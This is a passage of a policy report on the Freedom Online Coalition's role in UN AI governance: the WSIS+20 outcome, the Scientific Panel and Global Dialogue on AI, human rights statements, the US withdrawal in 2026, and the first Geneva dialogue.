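Neither side got all it wanted. The zero draft described internet governance as including "multilateral" processes and cited the part of the Tunis Agenda that reserves public policy for states. From the first revision onwards, governments instead used the compact's wording that internet governance must remain "global and multistakeholder". However, the final resolution keeps enhanced cooperation in the same paragraph, and the new dialogue among governments will give them a distinct place within the forum. An account by the RCC, a body of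 communications authorities from Russia and other post-Soviet states, lists the consolidation of a multilateral approach among the outcome's features. This description is hard to reconcile with the paragraph's wording, but it suggests that the argument will continue.

Negotiators reached a similar compromise on bringing the compact into WSIS. Drafts up to and including the second revision referred to "integration" between the two. In October, Switzerland had told members that Russia was uneasy about language on aligning them, and the third revision replaced the word with "coherence". UN agencies are to prepare a joint roadmap, but the compact keeps its own review in 2027.

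### Adoption and the United States

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 17 December 2025. Any government could have insisted on a vote, but the United States, then a member of the coalition, did not. It may not have supported the whole text, because a government can let a resolution pass and still reject parts of it in a statement. The United States still appeared to intend to stay in the coalition. It attended the Steering Committee's meeting on 4 December and had applied by 10 December for a seat on the committee for 2026, according to the coalition's minutes. It withdrew from the coalition early in 2026.

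## The UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, 2025–2026

The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, four months before it finished the WSIS+20 review. Governments had promised both in the compact but left most details open, including who would sit on the panel and how the dialogue would work. Spain and Costa Rica, both coalition members, co-facilitated the negotiations on the resolution.

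### What the resolution created

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

The experts' task is to bring together and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

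The Global Dialogue is a two-day meeting of governments and other stakeholders. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, includes sharing lessons and holding "open, transparent and inclusive discussions on AI governance". The discussions are meant to help AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to narrow digital divides. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue is the first platform with a General Assembly mandate where states and stakeholders discuss AI governance. Its two co-chairs write a summary, but the meeting does not make rules.

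The panel's experts present their annual report at the dialogue, where governments and others discuss it, but nobody has to act on the findings. Climate policy has a similar division of labour, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and governments negotiate elsewhere. Unlike participants in the dialogue, however, climate negotiators can agree a treaty.

### The June 2025 statement

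Two months before the resolution, some members of the Freedom Online Coalition published their requests in the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). The Netherlands led the drafting with its fellow co-chairs of the Task Force on AI and Human Rights, Germany and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). The statement updated the coalition's 2020 statement on the same subject. Each member chose whether to sign, and 24 of the 42 did, along with Taiwan as an observer.

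The drafters launched the statement on 25 June at the Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm. Ernst Noorman, the Dutch cyber ambassador, announced there that 21 countries had endorsed it, according to the session transcript, *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (Internet Governance Forum, 2025). That was exactly half the coalition's members, though Maria Adebahr, the German cyber ambassador, thought it was a majority. The Support Unit later recommended half as the minimum for publishing an opt-in statement.

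The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Norway did not sign, and neither did any of the coalition's four African members. Costa Rica signed, but Spain, its fellow co-facilitator, did not. The published text contains no reasons for these absences. Ghana was among the non-signatories, although the head of its Cyber Security Authority, Divine Selase Agbeti, spoke at the launch and named AI surveillance and disinformation among the most urgent risks.

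The signatories said that governments and others were already using AI systematically to suppress dissent, manipulate public debate and carry out unlawful surveillance. They called on states and companies not to develop, deploy or export systems that can predictably be used to undermine human rights. They also wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout an AI system's life, and governments to make this compulsory "where appropriate".

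Noorman said that a biased system for detecting welfare fraud had led to one of the Netherlands' worst human rights failures, and that correcting the harm to individuals was taking years. The country has since set up a public register, which by then listed more than a thousand algorithms used by government.

On the new UN bodies, the signatories made four requests:

- Governments and others should encourage both bodies to embed human rights in their "mandates, structures, deliberations, priorities, and outputs".
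- A wide range of stakeholders should take part throughout, including people from underrepresented regions and groups.
- The UN human rights office should have a role in both bodies. States should consider giving it more support so that it can monitor how AI affects human rights.
- The Scientific Panel should exchange information with environmental bodies linked to the UN, including the IPCC, on AI's emissions, energy use and demand for raw materials.

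Much of the wording is mild. For instance, signatories promised only to "seek to ensure and encourage" human rights in the two bodies, so a government could sign without committing to propose a particular clause in New York.

### From the Geneva meetings to the final text

The coalition also tried to inform the negotiations directly. Its New York network planned an online discussion of the two bodies for 4 April 2025, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly meeting 3 March 2025* (2025). In Geneva, member governments organised meetings with outside experts. According to the coalition's minutes, the Advisory Network thanked them in Lillestrøm on 22 June and said the meetings had helped shape contributions to the talks. The minutes do not identify which proposals came out of the meetings.

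The advisers were less happy with the draft text, which they reviewed before governments adopted the resolution in August. They called its human rights language weak, and inconsistent between the panel and the dialogue. They wanted the panel to draw on several scientific disciplines and on people with varied human rights experience. They also asked negotiators to clarify how the two bodies would work together and to resolve the tension between multistakeholder and multilateral approaches.

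| Request in June 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights in both bodies | A listed topic for the dialogue, but not part of the panel's stated task | Partly met |
| Wide participation | Dialogue involves all relevant stakeholders; panel balanced by region and gender | Largely met |
| Role for the UN human rights office | No specific role | Not met |
| Exchange with environmental bodies | No specific arrangement | Not met |

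The advisers' complaint about inconsistency still applies to the final text, which lists human rights as a subject for the dialogue but not for the panel. The panel's mandate to assess AI's "impacts" is broad enough to include human rights, but whether it studies them depends largely on who its members are.

Governments met some of the coalition's requests, but this is poor evidence of its influence. States had already agreed in the compact to a multidisciplinary panel with balanced geographical representation and to a dialogue involving all relevant stakeholders. Human rights could have reached the dialogue's agenda in several other ways. The requests for a role for the human rights office and for exchange with the IPCC were more distinctive, so their adoption would have been clearer evidence of influence, but neither appears in the resolution.

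### The United States leaves

On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition and the IPCC. The coalition's Support Unit was still waiting for written confirmation of the withdrawal on 28 January, according to *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #1 2026* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). The US formally notified Switzerland, the coalition's chair, in a letter on 10 February. The coalition responded publicly that it regretted the decision and remained open to working with the US again (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

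The administration said the organisations on the list were contrary to US interests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the withdrawals collectively, calling the bodies variously redundant, wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty.

The sovereignty argument is weak when applied to the coalition because the coalition cannot bind its members. The US, for example, was free to stay out of the AI statement. The charge of redundancy is stronger, since US diplomats had warned against adding a parallel negotiation to the WSIS+20 talks and many members already coordinate through the EU.

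Critics of such withdrawals usually argue that the government leaves others to shape the rules. In this case the coalition also lost a recent chair that had done a good deal of its drafting. But the remaining members may find it easier to agree on the UN's AI bodies, which the departing government opposes.

US opposition to the panel and the dialogue was separate from the US decision to leave the coalition. The General Assembly had created both bodies in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the US and Paraguay voted against. The US argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. By March it was rejecting both the panel and the dialogue, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment in March 2026* (2026), a report by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain.

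Neither body can regulate an AI company or instruct a government. The US objection therefore makes most sense as a concern that states could later use the panel's findings to argue for binding rules. Supporters can answer that governments need a shared account of the evidence whether or not they want such rules.

### Preparing for the dialogue

The coalition renewed the mandate of its Task Force on AI and Human Rights for 2026 through the silence procedure in December 2025. Germany, the Netherlands and ICNL remained co-chairs. In the draft mandate, they proposed to promote the coalition's positions on AI abroad, build members' knowledge of how AI affects human rights, and coordinate diplomacy so that stakeholders could take part in the dialogue. Luxembourg asked for more attention to AI's social and economic effects, according to the coalition's minutes.

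The task force began with technical standards and AI in public services. In February it held an online briefing on standards. The Netherlands concluded from the briefing that engineers and human rights specialists often work in different "languages" and that standards cannot replace binding law. The same month, the task force ran a session at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on AI in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that governments use for services such as identification and payments.

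Switzerland wanted the coalition to speak at the dialogue as well. On 25 February it proposed a joint statement that governments and the Advisory Network would both help write. This was meant to reflect the dialogue's openness to different groups. Other members broadly liked the idea and suggested human rights, particularly freedom of expression, as the main theme. They also raised questions about who would draft the statement and about the dialogue co-chairs' duty to remain neutral, according to the coalition's minutes.

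DENIC reported that Spain would host the Scientific Panel's first meeting from 22 to 24 April, with an initial report due by the end of June. The panel's 40 experts completed the report in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. That gave them time to review existing research but little opportunity to consult widely.

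### Who endorsed the July statement

The statement came out in July 2026 to coincide with the dialogue. Its headline attributes it to the coalition, and CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* treats it as the coalition's. *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, by the Nigerian press freedom organisation Media Rights Agenda, also credits the coalition but is more specific about who endorsed the statement, naming members of the Advisory Network's 2026–2028 cohort and former members from the 2024–2026 cohort.

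Neither account lists a government as a signatory, but a text adopted under the silence procedure would have no list of signatories. Governments may therefore have adopted the statement, with advisers adding their names, or the advisers may have been its only endorsers. The advisers' endorsement is documented, but these accounts do not establish that all 41 governments supported the text. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's plan for 2026, some coalition outputs are not adopted by consensus and may not reflect every member's position.

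The statement repeats much of the 2025 text, including the requests not to use AI for repression and to assess its effects on human rights. It goes further on inequality between countries. Its endorsers argued that a lack of infrastructure, expertise and institutional capacity keeps developing countries from participating fully in AI governance. They called for more investment in training, scientific cooperation among developing countries, and support for regional plans such as the African Union's AI strategy. The 2025 statement had dealt with underrepresented regions mainly through participation, training data and local-language AI.

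They also asked the dialogue to connect existing processes and avoid creating parallel structures. CADE lists the compact, WSIS, the Internet Governance Forum and UNESCO's work among those processes. Coalition members had made a similar argument in May 2024, before states agreed to create the dialogue. The request now concerned how to run it. The UN had already taken a practical step toward connecting these processes by holding the dialogue in the same week as the WSIS Forum and ITU's AI for Good summit.

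The Freedom Online Coalition was again one of several groups making the same point. In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition, an alliance of civil society organisations, had asked for close integration with existing UN initiatives, according to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026). Global Partners Digital also runs the Freedom Online Coalition's secretariat, so the ideas could easily have passed between the two coalitions.

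### The first dialogue

The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, focused on sexual deepfakes, most of which target women and girls.

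The Scientific Panel presented its report at the meeting. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that unequal access to infrastructure and advanced models left developing countries short of the skills to test systems, audit their safety and set standards. According to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (王 and 陈, 2026), he thought AI agents were widening the gap and that open-source AI could help countries build tools for local needs. He also praised China's training programmes through the UN.

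The co-chairs' summary covers human rights, the protection of children, AI divides between countries, infrastructure, and cooperation among states and stakeholders. It describes "emerging areas of convergence", which fall short of an agreement. The coalition's 2025 signatories had requested the inclusion of human rights, which appeared in this one of the dialogue's outputs. Governments, companies and academics at the meeting had all raised the subject, so it is hard to tell who was responsible for its inclusion.

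The EU, speaking for all its member states, emphasised that the whole UN membership was discussing AI governance in a dedicated meeting for the first time. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) gave equal importance to the active involvement of stakeholders. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that the EU wanted future discussions to rest on credible, independent science and warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technological advances at any cost.

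Civil society groups including the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance had a more basic objection to how the AI industry works. They told the dialogue that AI development had strengthened "neocolonial structures" and that a handful of US and Chinese companies dominated the technology. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes their figure for these companies' share of the world's AI data centre capacity, which is over 90 per cent. Human rights due diligence would not solve this problem, because companies can respect individual rights and still control the infrastructure others depend on.

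The two alliances nevertheless joined the Global Digital Rights Coalition and two other networks in assessing the meeting afterwards, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The groups called for more inclusive and effective AI governance based on human rights, and recommended ways to strengthen future dialogues. Groups that had argued for different models of internet governance thus agreed on how to improve the new forum, even if they disagreed about how far it should challenge corporate power.

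Switzerland has already used some of the coalition's language in preparing for an AI summit it will host in 2027. At a meeting immediately after the dialogue, Swiss official Rémy Friedmann cited the coalition's commitment to stronger representation of the Global South and said Switzerland would connect existing communities instead of creating new ones, according to the Global Network Initiative. The second UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.
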